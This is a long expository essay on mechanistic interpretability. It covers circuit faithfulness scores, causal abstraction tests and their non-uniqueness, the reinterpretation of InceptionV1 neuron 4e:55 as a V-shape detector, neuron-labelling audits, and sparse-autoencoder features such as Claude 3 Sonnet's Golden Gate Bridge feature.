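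The share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. If we average first, the circuit recovers 5/7, or 71%. If we divide first, it recovers 50% on one sentence and 200% on the other, which averages 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores, and that a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average, but often not on a particular sentence.

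Some of this variation is harmless, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. The model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems to play no part. But setting the activation to zero removes the information about positions, which the model needs. Both results are correct, and which connections belong to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

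Similarly, averaging over other names helps explain why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all rather than "the", because the ablated model still has the information that a name comes next. An explanation of one contrast may not explain the other, so researchers should say which they mean. The order of averaging, however, doesn't correspond to any question about GPT-2, and a score that changes from 71% to 125% depending on that order is not a good measure of how much researchers have explained.

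### Two formulas for exclusive-or

Even a perfect score would not show that an account is the only one that fits. The *exclusive-or* of two inputs, x and y, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

$$(x \text{ or } y) \text{ and not } (x \text{ and } y)$$
$$(x \text{ and not } y) \text{ or } (\text{not } x \text{ and } y)$$

The two formulas always give the same answer, so we can't tell from a network's inputs and outputs which one it uses. But their intermediate steps differ, because only the first computes whether at least one input is 1.

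Researchers test such claims with a method based on *causal abstraction*, a formal relation in which interventions on a simple algorithm and on matching parts of a network have matching effects. The test has five steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones.
2. Choose an *alignment*, which assigns each variable its own part of the network and says which activations count as which value.
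3. Take two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of one variable. Then run it on the base, but with that variable set to the noted value.
4. Do the same in the network, using the part aligned with that variable. This kind of patching is called an *interchange intervention*.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

The proportion of matching outputs is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats as a graded measure of how well the algorithm describes the network. The relation behind the test requires more than matching outputs. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, it is

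$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. The equation means that we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

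A small network shows what the test can and can't settle. Its first layer has three units. One is 1 if neither input is 1, another is 1 if both are, and a third copies x. In the second layer,

$$P = \text{ReLU}(\text{copy} - \text{neither} - \text{both}), \qquad Q = \text{ReLU}(1 - \text{copy} - \text{neither} - \text{both}),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output is P + Q, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

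| x | y | neither | both | copy | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test the first formula, we align "x or y" with the "neither" unit (with 0 and 1 swapped) and "x and y" with the "both" unit. With 1, 0 as the base and 0, 0 as the source, "x or y" is 0 on the source, and putting that value into the formula on the base changes its answer from 1 to 0. When we run the network on the base and set "neither" to 1, its value on the source, P, Q and the output are all 0, which matches the formula. All the other swaps match too, so the first formula scores 100%.

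The second formula also scores 100% if we align "x and not y" with P and "not x and y" with Q. The two formulas don't conflict here, because the network first works out "neither" and "both", then uses them to work out P and Q. Each formula describes one layer and skips the other. Someone who tested only one formula and got a perfect score might well claim, wrongly, to have found *the* algorithm, even though her formula correctly describes the units it covers.

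### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks they had trained. They asked whether the evidence and criteria single out one explanation, a property called *identifiability*. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or perfectly. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which makes it small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

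Some researchers look for a circuit first and then ask what it computes. Following this approach, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then labelled the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates, in every way consistent with the activations, which produced an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit and 45,543 in all.

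Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues did this with the two formulas above, searching for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each formula.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, a search of just the last few layers found 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

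These counts overstate the disagreement, because many of the labels differ only over combinations of values that never occur. In a circuit from another of Méloux and colleagues' exclusive-or networks, one neuron takes its input from two others, p ("not both inputs are 1") and q ("neither input is 1"). One interpretation labels the neuron "p or q", and another labels it "p". These labels differ only if p is false while q is true, and no input makes that happen. Méloux and colleagues fitted the labels to activations on ordinary inputs, so a researcher who patched p and q separately might be able to rule out one of the labels.

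The algorithm-first search also gives less chaotic results in that network. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for exclusive-or, and only four passed. These four are variations on a single idea, since all are built from "x and y" and "x or y", or their negations, and none uses "x and not y".

In the main example, though, both of the original formulas passed. Some such pairs may describe different stages of one computation, as in the hand-built network above, but Méloux and colleagues don't report how many do. Their results still show that a perfect score doesn't rule out other explanations, even for a network with six hidden neurons.

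### Maps that fit any algorithm

In a language model, a variable may be spread across many neurons, so researchers usually don't align variables with single neurons. They apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, and then align variables with parts of that list. To intervene, they swap some of the new numbers and convert the list back into activations. These maps are usually linear, so researchers are in effect looking for variables in directions in activation space.

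Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, then any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that does the task. The interventions here are interchange interventions, and the proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as strings of text can.
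2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. They show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third may fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

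The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every sentence produces different activations, then the activations encode the whole sentence. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the sentence, calculate the value of any variable we choose, and store that value in one place. After a swap, the same map can run in reverse to find activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm then matches the network perfectly, but the map has performed the algorithm's computation.

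Because of the fifth assumption, the theorem doesn't apply to networks that can't do the task, so Sutter and colleagues studied those with experiments. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and an algorithm for the name task whose single intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although these never learn the task.

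They didn't succeed with every algorithm. On another task, checking whether pairs of inputs are equal, they tried three algorithms, and the accuracy for one of them stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They suspect their non-linear map was too small.

Philosophers had a similar problem with the idea that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to the computation's. If any mapping is allowed, almost anything carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues describe the philosopher David Chalmers's reply, which required the system to have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Interchange interventions were supposed to test for this. Sutter and colleagues' result means the requirement is too weak if a "part" can be an arbitrarily complicated function of everything in a layer.

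### Restricting the maps, or testing them harder

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, and the same experiments provide some evidence for this. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. The most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. We can therefore learn something about the model from a high score with a linear map.

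But restricting the map assumes an answer to a question that interpretability is meant to investigate, which is how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which models seem to store some concepts non-linearly, and a researcher who allows only linear maps would miss or misdescribe them. They call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

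Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that they can combine causally unrelated parts of a network into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for, much as Makelov and colleagues' patch combined an idle unit with a silent one. With one of the more flexible kinds of map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even when a network and an algorithm agree under all the matching interventions, this may not show where in the network each variable is.

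Geiger and colleagues accept that lax rules for mappings allow too many claims about what a network represents, and they think researchers should address this by looking at generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues make a similar point about their own theorem, which shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

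However, generalisation has to mean more here than it usually does in machine learning. Sutter and colleagues scored their maps on held-out examples, and the untrained models still got 100%. The mistake is easy to spot there, because an algorithm that always gives the right name can't explain a model that outputs gibberish. It is harder to spot in a trained model, because a flexible map would give the same high score whether the algorithm was right or wrong. A better test would use inputs on which rival algorithms make different predictions, as Zhong and colleagues did to distinguish the clock from the pizza. Wang and colleagues' passages with two repeated names are a modest example of such a test, because a model that found the answer in another way might still have answered correctly.

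### Living with several explanations

Accounts of a network at different levels of detail, or for different purposes, can all be true, as with the two descriptions of a nerve cell. Méloux and colleagues agree, but say this doesn't explain their results, because they kept the level of detail and the purpose fixed.

Rival explanations can also be recodings of each other, as Geiger and colleagues illustrate with a circuit that takes four inputs. It checks whether the first pair match, checks whether the second pair match, and outputs whether those two results agree. Another circuit seems to use a different method, checking the first pair and separately computing the final answer directly from all four inputs. But we can tell from these two values whether the second pair match, because they match exactly when the two values agree. A one-to-one recoding therefore turns the second circuit into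 the first. The circuits differ in which interventions count as changing just one thing.

Rival explanations are less worrying when they can be translated into each other without loss. Anyone who understands one can then work out what the other implies about any intervention, and the question of which is real may have no answer. Méloux and colleagues mention two formulations of classical mechanics that postulate different basic quantities and make the same predictions. Physicists have shown that those formulations are equivalent, but nobody has shown this for most pairs of circuits that pass the same test. Two circuits with the same score on the sentences tested may give different results on the next one.

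Another option is to be pragmatic and settle for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues point out that when Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch could work through an unused pathway, defenders of alignment methods replied that the result still let them predict and manipulate the model. This is a fair reply, but the rival accounts may make different predictions in new circumstances, and nobody can check this without looking for the rivals.

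Sun and Toneva's test addresses a more limited question, whether two models share an algorithm that nobody has written down. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium solve the name task with the same circuit, and that the Pythia models use a different one. Sun and Toneva's similarity measure fits those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. So Wang and colleagues' circuit is an account of how GPT-2 does the task, not of how language models in general do it. The test can't show whether that account is correct.

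### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, sum up the problem as "Validation is not identification". A high faithfulness or alignment score measures what happened when researchers intervened. To conclude that a particular mechanism was responsible, we also need assumptions that rule out other ways of getting the same score. For patching, they list three: that the circuit includes every route by which the input affects the behaviour, that patching does not switch on a dormant route, and that the measured quantity captures the behaviour of interest.

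In a review of ten well-known interpretability papers, none had a section setting out such assumptions. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three did so with some caveats. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the claim, and both were mainly about how the methods fail.

Lin and Liu then had two people assess 30 papers. The assessors again found no section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers treated validation as identification, depending on how disagreements were resolved. This larger audit is weak evidence because the assessors read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper has a section on its assumptions, and they often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers in the first audit themselves, and say that neither audit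 can show how common the practice is.

Their argument is a point of logic, so it doesn't depend on the audits, but the results of Méloux and Sutter and their colleagues illustrate it well. They propose that authors say whether they are making a causal claim, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would follow if that assumption were false. They anticipate the objection that authors would fill such sections with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look out for this.

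Lin and Liu are hard on Wang and colleagues for never stating the assumption that the circuit includes every route and for not dealing with the danger of parallel routes. Wang and colleagues did not list these as assumptions, but they tested whether their circuit was complete, reported that it failed the hardest version of the test, and discovered that removing the name movers activates a backup route.

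## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, contains a neuron called 4e:55, named for its layer and its number within that layer. In 2020 *Zoom In*, a paper by an OpenAI team led by Chris Olah, described it as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). It became a standard example of polysemanticity. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the paper, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron, and that the common feature of the images is a V shape.

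The network's weights stayed the same between 2020 and 2026 and only the description changed, so the case shows what a better description adds and how to tell that it is better.

### From a list to a shape

*Zoom In* studied neurons by looking at the images that activate them most. It proposed, according to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, that networks are built from features, and that weights connect these features into circuits. If each neuron stands for one feature, a researcher can read a circuit off the weights between neurons. But if a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a strong weight from it to a later neuron could be passing on information about either. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a roadblock for the original project. Researchers generally attributed them to superposition, and many turned to tools that split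 activations into other units.

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to the neuron in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length. He writes that he had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times but had never spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common. When he did, it seemed obvious that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V.

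Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also activates for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* lists fox faces and V-shaped flames among the images that activate it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

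The flames and the pool table are the most useful of these, because someone who knew only the 2020 description would have expected no response to them. The inhibition by round shapes is also informative, because researchers who look only at the images with the highest activations never see what inhibits the neuron.

The new label is still rather loose. A dobermann has a narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so someone given only the words "V shape" might well have predicted the wrong result. The label also has to cover the cat legs in the 2020 description, which may or may not form a V.

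On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. This is a weaker claim than the essay's statement that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". If only the V matters, a plain V on a white background should activate the neuron as strongly as a cat's face with the same outline, and a cat's face squashed into a circle should not activate it. If cats and cars matter too, fur or headlights should make a difference even when the outline stays the same. The flames and the pool table are evidence against the view that only cats and cars matter, but they don't show whether the V alone matters.

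### A claim about the observer

"Polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron," Cammarata writes. He means that people call a neuron polysemantic when they have not yet found a single good description of it.

Whether a neuron responds to one thing or two can depend on the concepts the observer uses. For example, a neuron might take as input a point on a map, x units east and y units north of the centre, and have an activation of x + y, or zero if that sum is negative. An observer who thinks in terms of east and north will say that it responds to two things, since going in either direction raises the activation, while one who thinks in terms of north-east will say that it responds to one. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) makes the same point about two small networks that sort points into quadrants. One counts as monosemantic (each neuron has one meaning) and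 the other as polysemantic, but turning the axes by 45° would swap the labels. Barez and colleagues include the observer in their definition of a polysemantic neuron, which is one that responds to concepts that seem unrelated "from a human perspective".

So the number of meanings depends on the observer's vocabulary, but the activations don't. At a point 1 east and 3 south of the origin, x + y is −2 and the unit's activation is zero. The label "east or north" wrongly implies that the unit is active there, while "north-east of the diagonal" correctly implies that it is inactive. People can choose whichever concepts they like, but some predict the activations better than others.

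Cammarata's own list of reasons why a neuron may lack a good single description also limits his remark. The five reasons are bad tools, bad explanations based on those tools, poor learning by the network, a process he calls recursive generalisation, and superposition. Only the first two are about the observer. If a network uses one neuron to represent unrelated things because they rarely occur together, the neuron has several meanings regardless of who studies it. Researchers therefore have to find out which of the five reasons applies to each neuron.

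Ruling out superposition also would not show that neurons are the right units to label. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without it, for example when a network has no more features than neurons but stores them along directions that don't line up with the neurons. If a network tracked distance east (x) and north (y) with two units that computed x + y and x − y, both units would respond to both features, even though there were as many units as features.

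### Finding a concept or making one up

With a little effort, people can find something in common among almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. Italy produces them all. That makes a satisfying label for the neuron, but the label would be wrong if the neuron didn't respond to wine and shoes, which Italy also produces.

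Real neurons are harder to label. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dreyer and colleagues on another image classifier, ResNet50, in which one neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars. The only evidence that this neuron detects blunt things that stick out, such as a lipstick or a snout, is the two kinds of image that suggested the label. Another neuron in the same network responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The label "round dials" would cover the first two but not the birds.

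The V shape has more evidence for it than that, but how much more depends on the order of events. If Cammarata settled on the V and then tried a pool table, he made a successful prediction. If he found the pool table among the strongly activating images and then noticed its corner, it was one more example his description had to fit. He has also said that when he is stuck, he asks how he would describe a neuron if he could not use groups of nouns. That is a good way to come up with hypotheses, but it always yields a single description, so having one is not evidence that it is true.

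His best example of a discovered concept comes from a language model, where he found a neuron that activated mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses containing Base64 (a code that rewrites data as letters and digits) and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali gave "pr" again. In Base64, "press" becomes cHJlc3M= and "bread" becomes YnJlYWQ=, so the pattern isn't visible in the encoded text. He got the concept from ordinary text, and the decoded addresses could easily have contradicted it. If the concept is right, the neuron should also activate on the code for "press" but not on the code for "bread", which anyone with access to the model could check.

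Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by *recursive generalisation*. He thinks that during training, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then adds related ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He contrasts this with superposition, which puts unrelated things together.

This account links "iy" to "do it yourself" only through a chain of steps, whereas the V shape is a visible property that flames and cat faces share. Such chains are easy to construct. If nobody had thought of the V, someone could have proposed that 4e:55 first responded to cats, then to jaguars, and then to the cars of that name. Recursive generalisation is a claim about the order in which a neuron acquired its responses, so researchers can test it on copies of the network saved during training. If it is correct, the response to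 "iy" should appear before the response to "diy". Nanda and colleagues studied the training of their modular adder in a similar way.

Without such tests, the claim is hard to refute. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) quotes Cammarata, in Portuguese, as writing that almost the whole network is interpretable if we look closely enough. Whenever a search fails, he could reply that nobody looked closely enough.

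### Scoring a label

Bills and colleagues (2023) gave labels a way to fail. Their method, part of a project that Cammarata says he started at OpenAI, has three steps:

1. A language model sees texts together with a neuron's activation on each word, and writes a label.
2. A model that has only the label and a text guesses what the activations will be.
3. The label's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. A perfect set of guesses scores 1, and guesses that have nothing to do with the activations score about 0.

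The "days of the week" neuron in GPT-2 XL, which behaves oddly on Thursday and Philadelphia, can illustrate this. The numbers here are invented.

| Word | Real activation | Guess from "days of the week" | Guess from "days of the week except Thursday, and Philadelphia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Wednesday | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Thursday | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Philadelphia | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
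| **Score** | | **0.33** | **0.95** |

The second label is clumsy, but it fits these five words much better than the first. We can find out whether it captures anything about the neuron by testing it on words that nobody used to write it.

The real scores were mostly low. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only 1.7%, or about 5,200, counted as interpretable, and according to Head Topics, that was by the project's most generous measure. A low score can mean that no short label fits the neuron, that one model wrote a poor label, or that the other model applied a good label badly. The 1.7% therefore reflects both the neurons and the tools of 2023, which gives some support to Cammarata's complaint about bad tools.

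High scores concern only the inputs that activate a neuron, so a neuron with a high-scoring label may still fail a causal test, as Huang and colleagues found with labels from this project. Likewise, the evidence for the V shape shows what activates 4e:55 but not how the rest of the network uses its output. Cammarata now puts more weight on how the output is used. Hyperdimensional quotes him as thinking of neurons as "control flow", where the important thing is what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. By that standard, the V shape is an incomplete account. To complete it, researchers could ablate the neuron and see whether InceptionV1 gets worse at recognising bullet trains and flames as well as cats.

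Labels also depend on which dataset the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that a neuron in a language model could seem to represent different things in different datasets. This might be what happened with 4e:55. If a neuron responds to V shapes, the images that activate it most will be whatever V-shaped things the dataset includes. A dataset full of animals and vehicles would suggest cats and cars, and a dataset of house photographs might suggest gables.

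Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with living brains. In Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns that calling a neuron a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be misleading. People choose the test images by their own visual intuitions, so they may never show the animal the patterns that the neuron responds to most strongly. Wang and Carlos Ponce instead had a generative model make the images, guided by the neurons' responses.

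### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most widely repeated figures come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its *neuron poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with unrelated jobs at its two ends could appear in the audit as two poles with one main job each.

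Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. Head Topics notes that the percentages depend on thresholds. Cammarata also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, and has promised to cover them in more detail in a technical companion paper. Without that paper, other researchers can't check where he drew the line between one job and two.

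It would be wrong to read these figures as progress from 1.7% to 90%, as thezvi also warns, because the 1.7% is for whole neurons in a much older and smaller model and comes from a different test. Cammarata offers a fairer comparison. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning. The model's weights are the same as in 2023, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of only about four percentage points.

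However, "one main meaning" is an easier test to pass than a high correlation. The neuron in the table would probably pass it, since most of its activity is on days of the week, even though that label scores only 0.33. The rise from 1.7% to 70% must come partly from better tools and partly from the easier test. Researchers could separate the two effects by scoring the new labels with the old method.

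Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was first author of the modular addition study, makes a similar complaint. IBTimes UK reports that he finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The essay gives him grounds for this. It recommends that researchers count two or three meanings in the same neuron as a single group, because the network has put them together as similar. Cammarata may be right that the network treats them as similar, but that depends on what later layers do. If later layers respond in the same way whichever meaning has activated the neuron, the network itself groups the meanings. If they combine the neuron with others to tell the meanings apart, an account that merges them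 leaves out a distinction the network uses.

Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might together contribute to something that neither label suggests. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding one part, because each finding constrains the others, like answers in a crossword. The comparison is apt, but several wrong answers in a crossword can fit one another for quite a while before they clash with a clue. In a network, interventions serve as the clues, because they can expose explanations that are consistent with one another but wrong.

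Some OpenAI employees called the essay historic, while Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, stressed that nobody had yet peer-reviewed it. Part of the disagreement may be due to model size. *MonoQPM* (2026) says that polysemantic neurons reliably emerge when the data contain more relevant concepts than the network has neurons to encode them. Cammarata says that bigger models learn narrower neurons. Both can be true, in which case superposition could be common in small networks and rarer in large ones.

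### Scar, Simba and eighteen neurons

The essay does include one intervention. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

So the group affects the model's answer, but its label is less certain, because Simba is also a character in *The Lion King*. Someone who knew only the label "Lion King neurons" might have expected the model to give an answer unrelated to the film, rather than to name its hero instead of its villain.

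Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much such a demonstration establishes. He did not test Goodfire's neurons, but ran similar experiments on smaller models. In the first, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities, and he picked the 12 neurons whose removal reduced its performance most. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. The effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the 12 activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information specific to Paris or any other city. A researcher who had labelled them "capital of France" could have run the same removal test,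 with random neurons for comparison, and wrongly concluded that the label was correct.

The second experiment used two-step questions. One led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from him to Scar, without naming Simba. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In three small models, this made the answer begin with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never did. But the effect rarely required all 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, four to eight were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases in which patching the full group shifted the model's preference, patching either of two subsets with no neurons in common also shifted it.

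Yavuz identified these separate subsets from the models' scores and did not check the answers the models would write. Activations from an unrelated question also disrupted the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was not specific to Simba. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that more than one set of parts in a tiny model can pass the same test, and these results extend that finding to real language models. They also suggest that replacing the activations with ones from a different question of the same kind is a better control than using random neurons.

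Neurons can still be useful units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together, without choosing the behaviours in advance. It found thousands, whose functions included grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of being both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. This does not contradict Cammarata's 90%, which came from a different model and a much less strict test. But even if 90% of poles had readable labels, people could not necessarily explain 90% of a model's answers, because an answer also depends on how the neurons combine.

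## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: labels, steering and random networks

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a *sparse autoencoder* to find a direction in the activations of their language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list. When the researchers amplified this direction, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

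### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe first gives every feature on its list a number. If x is the list of activations in one layer, the number for feature i is

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This step is called encoding. To decode, the autoencoder multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's number and adds up the results:

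$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i.$$

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{\text{dec}}_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using features, with a weight set by λ. Multiplying each feature's activation by the length of its direction stops the autoencoder from reducing the penalty simply by making activations tiny and directions very long.

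Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the list has three features with directions of length 1. To keep things simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and the constants are zero. For activations of −1.1 and 1.7, encoding gives:

| Feature | Direction | Before ReLU | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | −1.10 | 0 |
| Bridges | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Bread | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.70 | 0 |

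Decoding gives 2.02 × (−0.6, 0.8), or about (−1.21, 1.62). The squared error is 0.02, and with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.20. Values of 1.2 for cats, 3.02 for bridges and 1 for bread would give the same reconstruction, but the penalty would be 0.52. Training therefore favours the description in which only the bridge feature is active, in line with the assumption that few features are active at once.

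### A feature for one bridge

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any point in a text. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and the features may not capture the rest.

The bridge feature comes from the longest list. Its strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. It activates on pictures of the bridge too, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. Someone who had only noticed a pattern in English phrases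 would have had no reason to expect the feature to activate on pictures.

All this supports the claim that when the feature is strongly active, the bridge is present. Templeton and colleagues say they had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature activates on text that fits its label. The feature is also only one of several that respond to the bridge. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active features included one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate" and one for famous landmarks.

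### What turning it up shows

The researchers steered the model by fixing the feature at ten times its highest normal activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe the procedure in *Steering LLMs?*. One encodes the activations, changes the chosen feature's value, decodes, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The rest of the model then runs on the result.

Templeton and colleagues regard the model's response as compelling evidence that their label matches how the model uses the feature. This is reasonable, because they labelled the feature by looking at what activates it, then used it to steer the model in conversations where the feature had been inactive. Its effect on the output could therefore have contradicted the label. Unit A in the three-digit network would have failed this test.

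However, ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range. In the example above, suppose that a text about cats gives activations of (3, 0) and that the bridge feature never goes above 2. Fixing the feature at 20 moves the activations to (−9, 16). Encoding that point again gives zero for cats, so the change has removed the subject of the text as well as adding the bridge. Later layers would receive activations far larger than any that occurred in training.

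A direction can also have a strong effect when someone steers with it and none in ordinary use. In the toy network that Makelov and colleagues built, the second unit is normally inactive, but adding 1 to it when the input is 1 raises the output from 1 to 3, which would suggest that the unit matters. The bridge feature does become active when a text mentions the bridge, but we can't learn from steering whether later layers then use it or another feature that is active at the same time.

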